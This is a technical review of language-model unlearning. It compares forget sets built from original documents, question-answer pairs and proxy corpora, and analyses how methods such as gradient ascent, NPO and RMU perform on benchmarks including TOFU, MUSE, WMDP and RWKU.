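# Choosing the Format of a Forget Set in Language Model Unlearning: Original Documents, Question-Answer Pairs and Proxy Corpora

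## Forget sets and the three formats they come in

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen data or knowledge and keeps everything else. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large collection of text, and some of that text can be recovered from the model afterwards. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* and found three main reasons for unlearning. The first is privacy, because a model may have memorized people's personal details and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a "right to be forgotten". The second is copyright, because a model that can recite a novel exposes its provider to lawsuits. The third is hazardous knowledge. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often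 talk a model out of refusing. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without the knowledge would be safer even when users succeed.

*The Erasure Illusion* (2025) separates data-level unlearning, which should yield a model that behaves as if it had never trained on certain exact texts, from knowledge-level unlearning, which should remove everything a model could learn or derive from those texts. Suppose a model trained on two newspaper articles about the same bankruptcy, and a developer removes one of them. If the model still knows about the bankruptcy from the other article, knowledge-level unlearning has failed even though data-level unlearning has succeeded.

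The obvious remedy is to delete the texts and train again from scratch. The resulting retrained model is the reference for successful unlearning, but producing it is rarely practical. Training a large model costs too much to repeat for each request, and requests keep arriving. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the GDPR allows 30 days for each one. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that people outside the company that built the model usually lack the training corpus as well. Having the corpus may not be enough, because one fact may have entered the model from many places. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares finding them all to searching for a needle in a haystack.

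Researchers therefore start from the finished model, called the target model, which still has the knowledge, and train it a little further. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. A forget set can consist of the original training documents, question-answer pairs about their content, or a proxy corpus, which is text on the same subject used in place of training data that nobody can identify or obtain.

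### The objective and five methods

Most methods minimize a sum of two terms over the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_r)$$

The forget loss falls as the model forgets the forget set $D_f$. The retain loss falls as the model performs well, or behaves as it did before, on the retain set $D_r$. Both are needed, because a model that answers "I don't know" to every question has forgotten the target but is useless. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two losses. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) applies it to the retain term, as above, whereas Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, apply it to the forget term, so a large $\lambda$ can mean mild unlearning in one paper and aggressive unlearning in the other.

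Unlearning methods usually build on the prediction loss $L(D)$, the average of $-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_t$ is the true next token and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss is high when the model gives the true token a low probability. The format of the forget set affects which tokens enter this average. Normally every token of running text is included, but usually only the answer tokens of a question-answer pair are.

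Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by minimizing $-L(D_f)$, which lowers the probability of each token in the forget set. This loss has no lower bound, and the downward pressure does not weaken once an example has become improbable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model soon produces gibberish and loses its other abilities, a failure they named catastrophic collapse.

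Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, so the loss becomes $-L(D_f) + L(D_r)$. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) draws one random retain example for each forget example, so the compute is proportional to the size of the forget set.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and keeps only the worse ones. For a prompt $x$ and an unwanted response $y$, its loss is

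$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $p_{\text{target}}$ is the probability under the target model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. As the ratio shrinks towards zero the loss does too, so the push fades for examples the model has already lost; as $\beta$ approaches zero, the method turns back into gradient ascent.

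Rejection tuning teaches the model a different reply without training against the unwanted answer. The builder pairs each question about the target with a response such as "I do not know the answer" and trains the model on these pairs in the ordinary way. Maini and colleagues used about a hundred wordings of the refusal and trained on retain examples at the same time.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations instead of its output. It minimizes $\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2$ on forget text at a chosen layer, where $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation vector, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ is a scale. It also keeps the activations on retain text close to those of a frozen copy of the original model, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes. If all forget text ends up at the same point,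 the later layers receive no information that distinguishes one fact from another.

Some of these methods suit one format. Rejection tuning needs a question to refuse, while RMU can work on any text. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) groups rejection tuning with question-answer pairs, and gradient ascent and NPO with running text. This grouping is a convention, not a requirement, since Maini and colleagues ran gradient ascent on question-answer pairs. Because of this convention, a published comparison of two methods may also be a comparison of two formats.

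### One fact in three formats

Suppose we want a model to forget that Tessa Orlund, a fictional marine biologist, moved her laboratory to the island of Hask in 1987.

| Format | What the forget set might contain | Tokens that carry the loss | What the builder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | "The ferry stopped running that autumn, so Orlund packed the tanks into a borrowed trawler and took the whole laboratory to Hask. It was 1987, and the island had one telephone." | All | The training text |
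| Question-answer pair | Question: In which year did Tessa Orlund move her laboratory to Hask? Answer: She moved it to Hask in 1987. | Usually the answer only | A list of facts |
| Proxy corpus | "Tessa Orlund is a marine biologist who studies cold-water sponges. Her laboratory, on Hask since the late 1980s, supplies specimens to several museums." | All | The name of the subject |

The document passage is text the model trained on. Much of it, including the trawler and the telephone, has nothing to do with the date, so a loss on every token penalizes those words along with "1987". The question-answer pair is much narrower, but it covers only what its author thought to ask, and a second pair would be needed to cover the sponges. The proxy passage is on the right subject but lacks the exact year. Whether a proxy corpus contains a particular fact depends on what its authors happened to write.

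The formats also differ in what the builder needs. To use original documents, the builder must have the training text and be able to find the relevant parts. A publisher has its own books and a developer has its corpus, but an outside researcher often has neither. Jin and colleagues also warn that feeding private or copyrighted text to the model a second time creates another chance for it to leak.

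Question-answer pairs require no original text, but someone must be able to list the facts. That is manageable for one person's biography, but not for a field like biosecurity, which Xu and colleagues describe as a domain that nobody can enumerate. They distinguish domain-level requests, which target a whole field like this, from instance-level requests, which name particular statements.

A proxy corpus requires the least starting material of the three formats. Given only the name of a subject, the builder can gather published writing about it or prompt the target model to write down what it has learned. Unlearning without access to the original training data is called data-blind, a term that *Confess What You Know* (2026) applies to the construction of forget sets. That paper evaluates data-blind sets made of question-answer pairs instead of running text, so the question-answer format does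 not show where a forget set's facts came from.

### Tests and scores

An evaluator also has to choose the test's format, which can differ from the forget set's. Qiu and colleagues divide the common tests into text completion and question answering, with two types of each.

In a continuation test, the model receives the opening of a passage ("The ferry stopped running that autumn, so Orlund packed") and the evaluator compares what it writes next with the original. This measures verbatim memorization, the ability to continue a training passage word for word. The test is easy to prepare because any document will serve, but it can only test what comes at the end of the passage. A fill-in-the-blank test can put the gap anywhere, as in "Tessa Orlund moved her laboratory to Hask in ____", and the expected answer is a word or two. Both tests allow answers other than the expected one. For example,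 "a storm" fits that blank as grammatically as "1987".

An open question ("When did Orlund's laboratory come to Hask?") removes most of this ambiguity. It measures knowledge memorization, the ability to answer questions about what a passage says, regardless of its wording. In a multiple-choice question, the model picks the letter of one of several listed years. This format is easy to grade, but the model can easily guess the right answer. It can also expose knowledge that an open question misses, since the model has to pick a listed option and cannot make up an answer. Other types include the true/false and assertion-reason questions in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026). *LACUNA* (2026) defines successful unlearning partly by its effect on paraphrased prompts that were absent from the forget set, to which the unlearning should extend.

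Three scores recur in the results. Answer probability is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer $a$ after the question $q$. Because long answers get small probabilities due to their length alone, Maini and colleagues normalize the score as $P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$, where $|a|$ is the number of tokens. An answer of four tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a joint probability of about 0.06 and a normalized probability of 0.5.

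ROUGE-L scores the text a model writes by finding the longest sequence of words that it shares with the reference in the same order, allowing gaps. The recall version divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference. Against the reference "She moved it to Hask in 1987", the false answer "She moved it to Hask in 1992" scores six sevenths, or 0.86, while the correct answer "1987" scores 0.14. This is a serious weakness when the fact is one word in a long sentence. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, found that ROUGE-L often misjudged answers with the same meaning, and had another language model grade the responses instead.

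Probability and overlap can disagree, which is a reason to report both. Maini and colleagues describe a model that starts giving wrong answers while the probability of the right one doesn't change, and call this an illusion of forgetting. The probability can also drop while the right answer remains the most likely one, so the model keeps giving it.

Multiple-choice questions are scored by accuracy, and the goal is chance level, which is 25 percent with four options. A score of zero would be a bad sign, since a model could hardly avoid the right answer every time without recognizing it. Probability and ROUGE-L have no such fixed target. A model that never saw the Orlund article would still share a few words with the reference, so it makes sense to compare scores with those of a retrained model. Benchmarks can include a retrained model because they work on a small scale. Researchers fine-tune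 one copy of a model on the whole of a small collection and another copy on the retain part alone.

Four benchmarks, all published in 2024, made these formats common.

- TOFU popularized question-answer pairs, with a forget set about fictitious authors.
- MUSE did the same for documents, using news articles and the Harry Potter books.
- WMDP established proxy literature, with research papers and code-hosting pages standing in for whatever taught a model about biological and cyber weapons.
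- RWKU brought in data-blind unlearning of real people: it supplies 200 famous names and no forget corpus at all.

Of the four benchmarks, only TOFU uses the same format for the forget set and the test. MUSE tests models with questions as well as text continuation, and WMDP uses multiple-choice questions. RWKU uses fill-in-the-blank prompts and questions, though most of its methods unlearn from descriptive text.

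## How the format determines what gets suppressed

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token after every possible text. A fact such as "Orlund moved her laboratory to Hask in 1987" affects a great many of these probabilities and is not stored as one entry that a developer can delete. An unlearning loss includes only a few of the affected probabilities, and the format of the forget set determines which ones.

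### The two losses side by side

The document loss covers every token, given the text before it. For a passage with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$L_{\text{doc}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The question-answer loss covers only the answer. For a question $q$ and an answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$ it is

$$L_{\text{QA}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(a_j \mid q, a_{<j})$$

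Gradient ascent raises the loss by lowering the probabilities used to compute it. On the Orlund passage, it makes "1987" less likely after all the text up to "It was". On the Orlund pair, it makes "1987" less likely after the question and the words "She moved it to Hask in". Both losses include the year, but they share no conditional probability. If forgetting the passage changes the answer to the question, it does so because the same parameters produce both probabilities.

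The question serves only as context, so its words don't contribute to the loss. Because the move of Orlund's laboratory to Hask appears in the question, this pair targets the date of the move but not the move itself.

Rejection tuning uses the same pair but raises the probability of "I do not know" after the question. Because probabilities sum to one, "She" becomes less likely as the first word of the reply. The loss does not directly lower the probability of "1987" after "She moved it to Hask in", so a user who supplies those words may still get the year.

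Some probabilities are in neither loss. Ye and colleagues give the example of a model that no longer produces "1947" as Stephen King's year of birth but still picks the letter next to 1947 in a multiple-choice question. The forget set contained the year but not the letter, so unlearning had no direct effect on the letter's probability.

### Weight in the loss

If a fact occupies three tokens of a 200-token passage, those tokens have 1.5 percent of the weight in the averaged document loss. In a question-answer pair whose answer consists of the same three tokens, they have all the weight. In a ten-token answer, the fact's share would be 30 percent, which is still twenty times its share in the document.

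How strongly a training step affects a token depends partly on the token's weight in the loss and partly on how confident the model already is, so weight alone doesn't show that documents are a poor way to remove a fact. Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the true token's own logit is $1-p$. This is 0.01 for a token that the model predicts with probability 0.99, and 0.5 for one that it predicts with probability 0.5.

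Suppose the three fact tokens have probability 0.5 and the other 197 have probability 0.99. The fact's pushes add up to 1.5 and the others to 1.97, so the fact gets 43 percent of the total, though it has only 1.5 percent of the weight. If we swap the probabilities, as might happen with a well-memorized date in unpredictable prose, the fact's share falls to 0.03 percent. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) found that informative tokens tend to have higher entropy than structural ones, so the model is less certain where they occur. That makes the first case more typical, though a model that has memorized a passage word for word may be certain of every token.

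The form of the loss also affects what gets suppressed. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, write the gradient of each token's term in gradient ascent as $\nabla p / p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The factor $1/p$ grows as the token becomes less likely, so ascent keeps suppressing tokens that the model is already unlikely to produce. They blame this factor for most of the method's damage and counter it by multiplying each token's term by $p^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant.

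In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) tested token choice and loss shape separately. They call names, dates and similar tokens forget-specific, and function words, punctuation and stock phrasing structural. They used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU's question-answer pairs, whose full-sentence answers contain many structural tokens. The score was the percentage drop in performance on the forget set minus the percentage drop on the retain set. Plain gradient ascent scored 39.5, even with perfect labels that restricted it to forget-specific tokens. A loss similar to the one from Wang, Zhou and colleagues scored 41.5 when applied to all answer tokens without labels. Combining the labels with a loss of this kind, $p^\beta \log p$, scored 86.2. This loss stops lowering $p$ at $e^{-1/\beta}$, which is about 0.14 for $\beta = 0.5$.

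So concentrating the loss on the right tokens can help a great deal, but much less if the method has no built-in stopping point. These results come from single runs. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) also acknowledges that applying the loss only to selected tokens changes the effective size of the gradient. A fact-only loss may therefore perform better partly because its updates are larger.

With NPO, the length of the example also matters, because the probability ratio in its loss covers the whole response. If $r$ is this ratio, the NPO gradient equals the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which falls from 1 toward 0 as $r$ shrinks. Suppose every token has lost 5 percent of its probability. For a three-token answer, $r$ is 0.86, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is still 0.99. For a 200-token passage, $r$ is 0.00004 and the factor is 0.53. In a long document,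 the NPO gradient can therefore shrink because the passage as a whole has become unlikely, even though the probability of the tokens that state the fact has hardly changed.

### When forgetting a document affects a question

The remaining issue is whether the two formats use the same parameters, and a short derivation makes this precise. Let $g_F$ be the gradient of the loss on the forget set $F$, and $g_D$ the gradient of the loss on some other set $D$, such as a test question. One step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to

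$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F$$

For a small step, the loss on $D$ changes by approximately the movement of the parameters times the slope of that loss. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

$$L_D(\theta') \approx L_D(\theta) + (\theta' - \theta)\cdot g_D$$

Substituting the first line into the second gives

$$\Delta L_D \approx \eta\; g_F \cdot g_D$$

The dot is an inner product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. If it is positive, forgetting $F$ also raises the loss on $D$. If it is zero, the loss on $D$ does not change, and if it is negative, the loss falls. *Confess What You Know* uses the rule to study forget sets that do not match a model's knowledge, and treats it as a guide to the sign and order of effects in a single step. The gradients change during training, so the rule does not predict the result of a full run.

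The rule also shows how the 1.5 percent enters. The gradient of an averaged document loss is the average of its tokens' gradients, so we can split it into the part from the fact and the part from everything else. With $Q$ for the question about Orlund's move,

$$g_{\text{doc}} \cdot g_Q = 0.015\; g_{\text{fact}} \cdot g_Q + 0.985\; g_{\text{rest}} \cdot g_Q$$

The table gives invented values for the two products, with a step size of 0.01. The last column is the normalized probability of the right answer after one step, starting from 0.500. This probability equals $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the average loss on the answer.

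| What the model trains on | $g_{\text{fact}} \cdot g_Q$ | $g_{\text{rest}} \cdot g_Q$ | Change in the question's loss | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question-answer pair itself | 20 | none | +0.200 | 0.409 |
| Document, only the fact overlaps with the question | 20 | 0 | +0.003 | 0.499 |
| Document, the other text overlaps too | 20 | 2 | +0.023 | 0.489 |
| Document, no shared parameters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
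| Document, the other text pulls the opposite way | 20 | −1 | −0.007 | 0.503 |

When only the fact overlaps, the document has 1.5 percent of the pair's effect, as expected from the token count. When the other text overlaps as well, the effect is more than seven times larger, and 87 percent of it comes from tokens that are not part of the fact. This could happen if lowering the probability of "laboratory" and "Hask" weakens the model's associations with Orlund in general. In the fourth case, the model generates the passage with one set of parameters and answers the question with another, so unlearning can remove the passage completely and leave the answer intact. In the last case, forgetting the passage slightly improves the answer, perhaps because making literary prose less likely makes a plain reply more likely.

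A builder can compensate for a small positive product with more steps or a larger step size, but this does more damage elsewhere. Neither change helps while the product is zero.

The overlap between real gradients does not follow meaning very closely. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, unlearned "The capital of France is Paris" in a small Llama model and compared the resulting update with the updates for other sentences, using cosine similarity (an inner product that ignores the vectors' lengths). On a scale where the Paris sentence itself scores 100 percent, "The capital of Spain is Madrid", a different fact in the same words, scored 84 percent. The original fact scored 54 percent in German and 16 percent in Russian. For this sentence, at least, the wording predicted collateral forgetting better than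 the fact did.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues tracked the same kind of product through full unlearning runs on TOFU. Gradient ascent damaged the model's performance on data that should have survived about as much as on the forget set, and the damage followed the same course. These runs used the question-answer format, so computing the loss only on the answer does not confine the effect to the answer.

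### Why RMU may be different

The RMU loss is computed from the activations at each position in the forget text, not from next-token predictions. A position counts the same whether the next word is "the" or "1987", and the model's confidence in that word does not directly affect the loss. The 1.5 percent calculation therefore does not apply to RMU. RMU's effect on a test question depends on which contexts the forget set contains and how similar their activations are to those the question produces.

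If the name "Tessa Orlund" produces similar activations in the ferry passage and in a question, then disturbing them in one will disturb them in the other, whatever form the answer takes. If the activations depend heavily on the surrounding text, RMU's effect will depend on the forget set's format as much as gradient ascent's does. The first-order rule still applies, with the gradient of the RMU loss in place of $g_F$ and the sign reversed, because RMU lowers its loss instead of raising it.

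Sondej and Yang unlearned facts from the WMDP benchmark and found that losses on the model's output strongly suppressed recall of the answers but did not stop the model from recognizing them in multiple-choice questions. Losses on internal representations suppressed both recall and recognition. These losses push activations away from their original values, while RMU pushes them towards a random target, so the result may not hold exactly for RMU.

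RMU also works with question-answer pairs. Yüce and colleagues carefully tuned every method on TOFU with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and RMU scored 85.9, which contradicts earlier reports that it did poorly there. Only their own method, at 91.7, and JensUn, at 88.3, scored higher, and JensUn badly damaged the model's writing. RMU seems to be associated with running text partly because people had put little effort into tuning it on other formats.

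### How the model learned the fact

The overlap between two gradients depends on the model, and therefore on its training text. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, kept the facts constant and varied the text that taught them. They built two datasets about invented people:

- Eval-DU+ has 862 family and biographical facts about 100 people, written as sentences such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father." Training used the loss on every token.
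- TOFU+ has 20 question-answer pairs for each of TOFU's 200 authors. Training used the loss on the answer tokens only.

The datasets thus correspond to the two losses above. But they differ in their facts as well as their format, so a gap between them is only weak evidence about the effect of format alone.

The researchers fine-tuned models on several versions of each dataset and then tried to remove some of the facts. They used gradient ascent and a method called task vector, which trains a copy of the model to overfit the forget set and then subtracts the resulting change from the original parameters. The forget set described each fact in one or three wordings that were absent from training, and the test used yet another wording.

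They ran each method at a range of strengths and plotted the knowledge that should survive against the knowledge that should disappear, each as a fraction of its starting value. The score is the area under this curve. A score of 0.5 means that both kinds of knowledge fade at the same rate, so the method is not selective at all, and higher is better. These are the results for gradient ascent with one wording per fact in the forget set:

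| Training text | Llama2-7B, sentences | Gemma2-2B, sentences | Llama2-7B, question-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording per fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Three wordings for facts to forget, one for the rest | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Three wordings for facts to keep, one for the rest | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Three wordings for all facts | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Mixed paragraphs, removing scattered facts | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
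| Mixed paragraphs, removing whole paragraphs | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Paragraphs with one fact per sentence, removing scattered facts | 0.61 | 0.57 | not tested |

A fact that the model had learned in three wordings was harder to remove cleanly. Extra wordings of the facts meant to be kept protected those facts, and extra wordings of all the facts helped overall. The paper calls these effects consistent, which is mostly true, though its full tables include some ties and a small reversal. However, a fact with three wordings also appears three times as often in training, so the model may have learned it better for that reason alone. A control group with one sentence repeated three times would have separated the effect of repetition from the effect of varied wording.

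When the training text combined all the facts about a person in one paragraph, removing scattered facts from the two sentence-trained models failed almost completely. The models lost about as much of the knowledge they were meant to keep as of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Writing each fact as its own sentence within the paragraph restored most of the selectivity. Removing everything about a person at once also worked better than removing scattered facts, though this comparison also changed which facts were to be forgotten.

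In all of these runs, each text in the forget set was short and covered one fact. Training on paragraphs had entangled the facts in the model, and separating them in the forget set did not undo this. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the facts in a paragraph together and may attach them all to the person's name. In terms of the rule above, the gradients for a fact to forget and a fact to keep would then have a large inner product, but Wu and colleagues did not measure this.

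Including more wordings of each fact in the forget set helped in some cases. For models trained on one wording per fact, using task vector on the sentences with three wordings instead of one raised the score from 0.62 to 0.69 for Llama2-7B and from 0.59 to 0.66 for Gemma2-2B. On the question-answer pairs, the score stayed at 0.59. That dataset leaves little room for differences because, even before unlearning, the model gave the right answer an average probability of only 0.12 in a new wording, compared with 0.99 in the wording it had trained on.

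All the models in the study learned the facts by fine-tuning. Facts learned in pretraining usually appear in many documents, in many wordings and next to many other facts, so a real unlearning request probably combines the difficulties that the experiment separated.

### Damaged and reworded forget sets

Wu and colleagues varied the training text, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, varied the forget set. They degraded running text in three ways. For masking, they hid a random 30 percent of the tokens. For rewriting, they had the target model paraphrase each passage and told it to keep the meaning. For watermarking, they used two systems, KGW and SynthID, to add a hidden statistical pattern to the rewritten text that marks it as machine-written.

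They ran RMU on the biology part of WMDP and NPO on the Harry Potter books from MUSE. The first two results columns below show the percentage of correct answers, and MMLU tests general knowledge. The next two show MUSE's scores on questions about the books and about the material to keep. Privacy leakage measures how well an outsider can tell that a text was in the training data, and the ideal is zero.

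| Forget text | RMU: WMDP | RMU: MMLU | NPO: books | NPO: material to keep | NPO: privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9 | 58.1 | 59.4 | 66.9 | −57.5 |
| Original | 32.3 | 56.9 | 1.2 | 57.2 | −42.1 |
| Masked | 33.8 | 56.3 | 0.3 | 55.3 | −49.4 |
| Rewritten | 31.4 | 56.8 | 0.0 | 50.7 | −53.4 |
| Watermarked, KGW | 31.3 | 56.9 | 1.0 | 56.9 | −53.5 |
| Watermarked, SynthID | 32.2 | 56.8 | 1.1 | 56.4 | −48.7 |

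Damaging the text made little difference to how much the models forgot. The score for reciting the books fell from 99.8 to almost zero in every case, even when the forget set contained only paraphrases. The models also forgot much the same things. After RMU with any of the degraded sets, more than 93 percent of the wrong answers on WMDP overlapped with those after RMU with the original text.

Forgetting weakened when masking went much beyond 30 percent. It also weakened with the strongest KGW watermark, which turned the passages into broken English with few specifics. WMDP accuracy after RMU was then 37.6 percent instead of 32.3.

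The rewritten text did worse than the original in the last two columns. Unlearning on it scored 6.5 points lower on the material to keep and left privacy leakage at −53.4, close to the −57.5 of a model that had unlearned nothing. Even the original text only brought leakage to −42.1. These figures do not support the paper's description of the suppression of leakage as strong. A paraphrase is a poor substitute for the original in data-level unlearning, where the goal is to remove the traces of particular documents.

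To explain the robustness, the researchers had a language model pick out the salient tokens, those most important for removing the biological knowledge. Rewriting preserved 94.5 percent of them and masking preserved 89.4 percent. Random masking should leave only about 70 percent, so the masking figure is higher than expected, possibly because a term masked in one place still appears in another. RMU worked about as well on the salient tokens alone as on the full text, so much of an ordinary document may add little to the forgetting.

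### Meaning and surface form

Both studies indicate that a forget set does not have to repeat the training text. Wu and colleagues unlearned without using the training wording, and most of their scores were still above 0.5. This helps builders who lack the original documents, at least if their goal is to stop the model from answering questions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that deep semantic cues guide unlearning more than shallow lexical patterns do, but their evidence does not quite establish that. They measured how much meaning survived by counting surviving words, and a rewrite that keeps 94.5 percent of the important words also keeps most of the relevant wording. Separating the effects of meaning and wording would require a forget set that has the same meaning in different words, such as a translation. Sondej and Yang's figures for German and Russian suggest that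 a translation would work less well.

Some of the robustness may also come from how broadly the methods damage the model. A method that disables a model on a whole subject will be insensitive to the wording of the examples. After unlearning, the RMU models continued biology passages with line breaks and punctuation marks. NPO on WMDP lowered the general knowledge score from 58.1 to 44.4 percent even with the original forget text.

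Rewording the test instead gives a different result. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* reports high error rates on the exact questions used for unlearning and much lower ones on rephrased questions about the same claims. The two findings are compatible. The many paraphrased biology articles still mention the same viruses and techniques as the test, while a single question-answer pair lowers the probability of one answer in one context. It seems safest to vary the sentences in a forget set freely but keep the names, dates and technical terms exactly as users would write them.

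## Building a forget set from the original documents

Original documents are the natural forget set when the goal is to stop a model from reproducing a text word for word. A model recites a passage by predicting each word from the words before it, and the loss on the documents is computed on exactly those predictions. Documents also suit data-level requests, which aim to remove the traces of particular texts. Unlearning the Harry Potter books from paraphrases left more of those traces than unlearning from the books themselves.

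The case for using original documents is weaker when the content matters more than the wording. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), NPO reduced exact copying of a set of stories to zero, but the model may still have produced the same stories in other words. Only some rights holders would accept that. Synthetic textbooks can work better than excerpts for removing knowledge of the Harry Potter novels, according to *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025).

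### Finding every copy

Suppose a publisher asks a developer to stop a model from reciting the book with the ferry passage. The publisher can supply the book, but the model may also have learned the passage from reviews, student essays and pirated copies. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) use the term "corpus footprint" for all the text that could support a recitation of the work.

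A search of one of the OLMo 3 models' training corpora looked for word sequences from songs and books. For "Never Gonna Give You Up", 94 percent of the lyrics lay within matching sequences of at least five words, and 56 percent within sequences of at least 25. The matches came from at least 147 documents. The lyrics also appeared in unexpected documents, such as a Python file and a sandwich review. Across all the works, the median search returned 119 documents.

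Exact matching finds only some of the places where the content appears in the training data. It misses paraphrases and translations, and even a difference in spacing or capitalization is enough to prevent a match. A match also doesn't prove that the model learned the passage from that document.

Jha and colleagues tried two search tools, BM25 and Infini-gram-mini. BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. For this search, they split the corpus into overlapping segments of up to 2,000 characters and kept the 100 best segments for each work. Infini-gram-mini finds exact strings. They looked for the longest string starting at each character of the work that also occurs in the corpus, and kept the 100 longest.

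Unlearning a document can fail if the forget set misses its near-duplicates. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, fine-tuned small language models on questions and answers that included 50 rewordings of each target, then unlearned the target alone with eight methods. In most cases, the models' answers to the reworded questions scored lower than before unlearning but higher than before fine-tuning. The paper describes this as a minimal effect on the rewordings, though such scores could also mean considerable forgetting. The target itself was also harder to unlearn when its rewordings had been in the training data. In image classifiers, the researchers could reconstruct the target even after retraining without it, because its near-copies were still in the training data.

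The language experiments used question-answer pairs, but the problem should be the same for documents. Any copies the search finds belong in the forget set. The builder should also check the retain set for copies, because they would train the model on the passage it is supposed to forget.

### Cutting the text into chunks

A book is too long for a single training example. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, cut their text into blocks of 512 tokens. Jha and colleagues used much shorter windows of 200 characters. They used the first 100 characters as the prompt and computed the loss only on the other 100.

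If the blocks don't overlap, a prompt can fall at the end of one block and its continuation at the start of the next. No training example then contains both, so training doesn't directly lower the probability of that continuation after that prompt. The builder can fix this by making neighboring blocks overlap by at least the combined length of the prompt and continuation they want to suppress.

Using overlapping windows requires more compute. Jha and colleagues started a new window every ten characters, which turns a 2,000-character segment into 181 windows and sends about 18 times as much text through the model. Overlap also lets one document dominate the forget set. To prevent this, they deleted repeated windows and kept at most 128 per work. They first took up to four windows from each document, in order of search rank, then filled any remaining places by taking windows from the documents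 in turn.

NPO's gradient fades once a chunk as a whole has become unlikely, which is a drawback of using very long chunks. Very short chunks give the model little context, so the forgetting may not carry over to prompts in which a user pastes a whole page.

A forget set's content matters as well as its length. Wu and colleagues tried to remove everything about a person from models trained on paragraphs. The original paragraphs made a better forget set than newly written sentences with one fact each. With gradient ascent on Llama2-7B, the paragraphs scored 0.66 and the sentences 0.56, where 0.5 means no selectivity. The paragraphs scored higher for all three models and both unlearning methods.

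The original paragraphs still scored higher when only scattered facts had to be removed, even though they also contained facts that the model was supposed to keep. But the scores were only 0.53 to 0.61, so neither kind of forget set worked well. Where possible, a builder should therefore divide the material so that facts to remove and facts to keep fall in separate units, and then remove whole units.

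### Leaving out shared language

Much of any document is ordinary language. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of a character who introduces himself with "My name is". If unlearning penalizes the name that follows, the model may forget what "my name is" means instead of what it knows about the book.

Some passages in an original document come from other works. The Weeknd's song "Red Terror" quotes a poem from 1910, and about 20 percent of the song's lyrics match text in a training corpus that predates it. Unlearning the full lyrics would also train the model against the poem. Idioms, public-domain quotations and license notices raise the same problem.

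Dropping every phrase that is common in the corpus could remove the most important part of the forget set. Jha and colleagues found that models tend to recite the passages with the most copies, such as choruses and famous lines. A builder has to distinguish phrases that are common because people copied this work from phrases that would be common anyway. The date and source of each match help with this, but the number of matches does not.

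Wang, Zhang and colleagues hid a random 30 percent of the tokens with little effect on forgetting, so deleting a doubtful passage, even by mistake, probably does little harm. Deleting a famous line is different from deleting at random, however, if that line is what the model recites.

### Choosing a retain set

In principle the retain set could be all the rest of the training data, but that is far too much to train on. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* describes three kinds of smaller set, which it calls neighbors of the forget set:

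- Direct neighbors are closely connected to the target, such as the island of Hask or Orlund's colleagues.
- Indirect neighbors are similar but not connected, such as other marine biologists.
- Syntactic neighbors have the same sentence form as the forget examples, whatever their subject.

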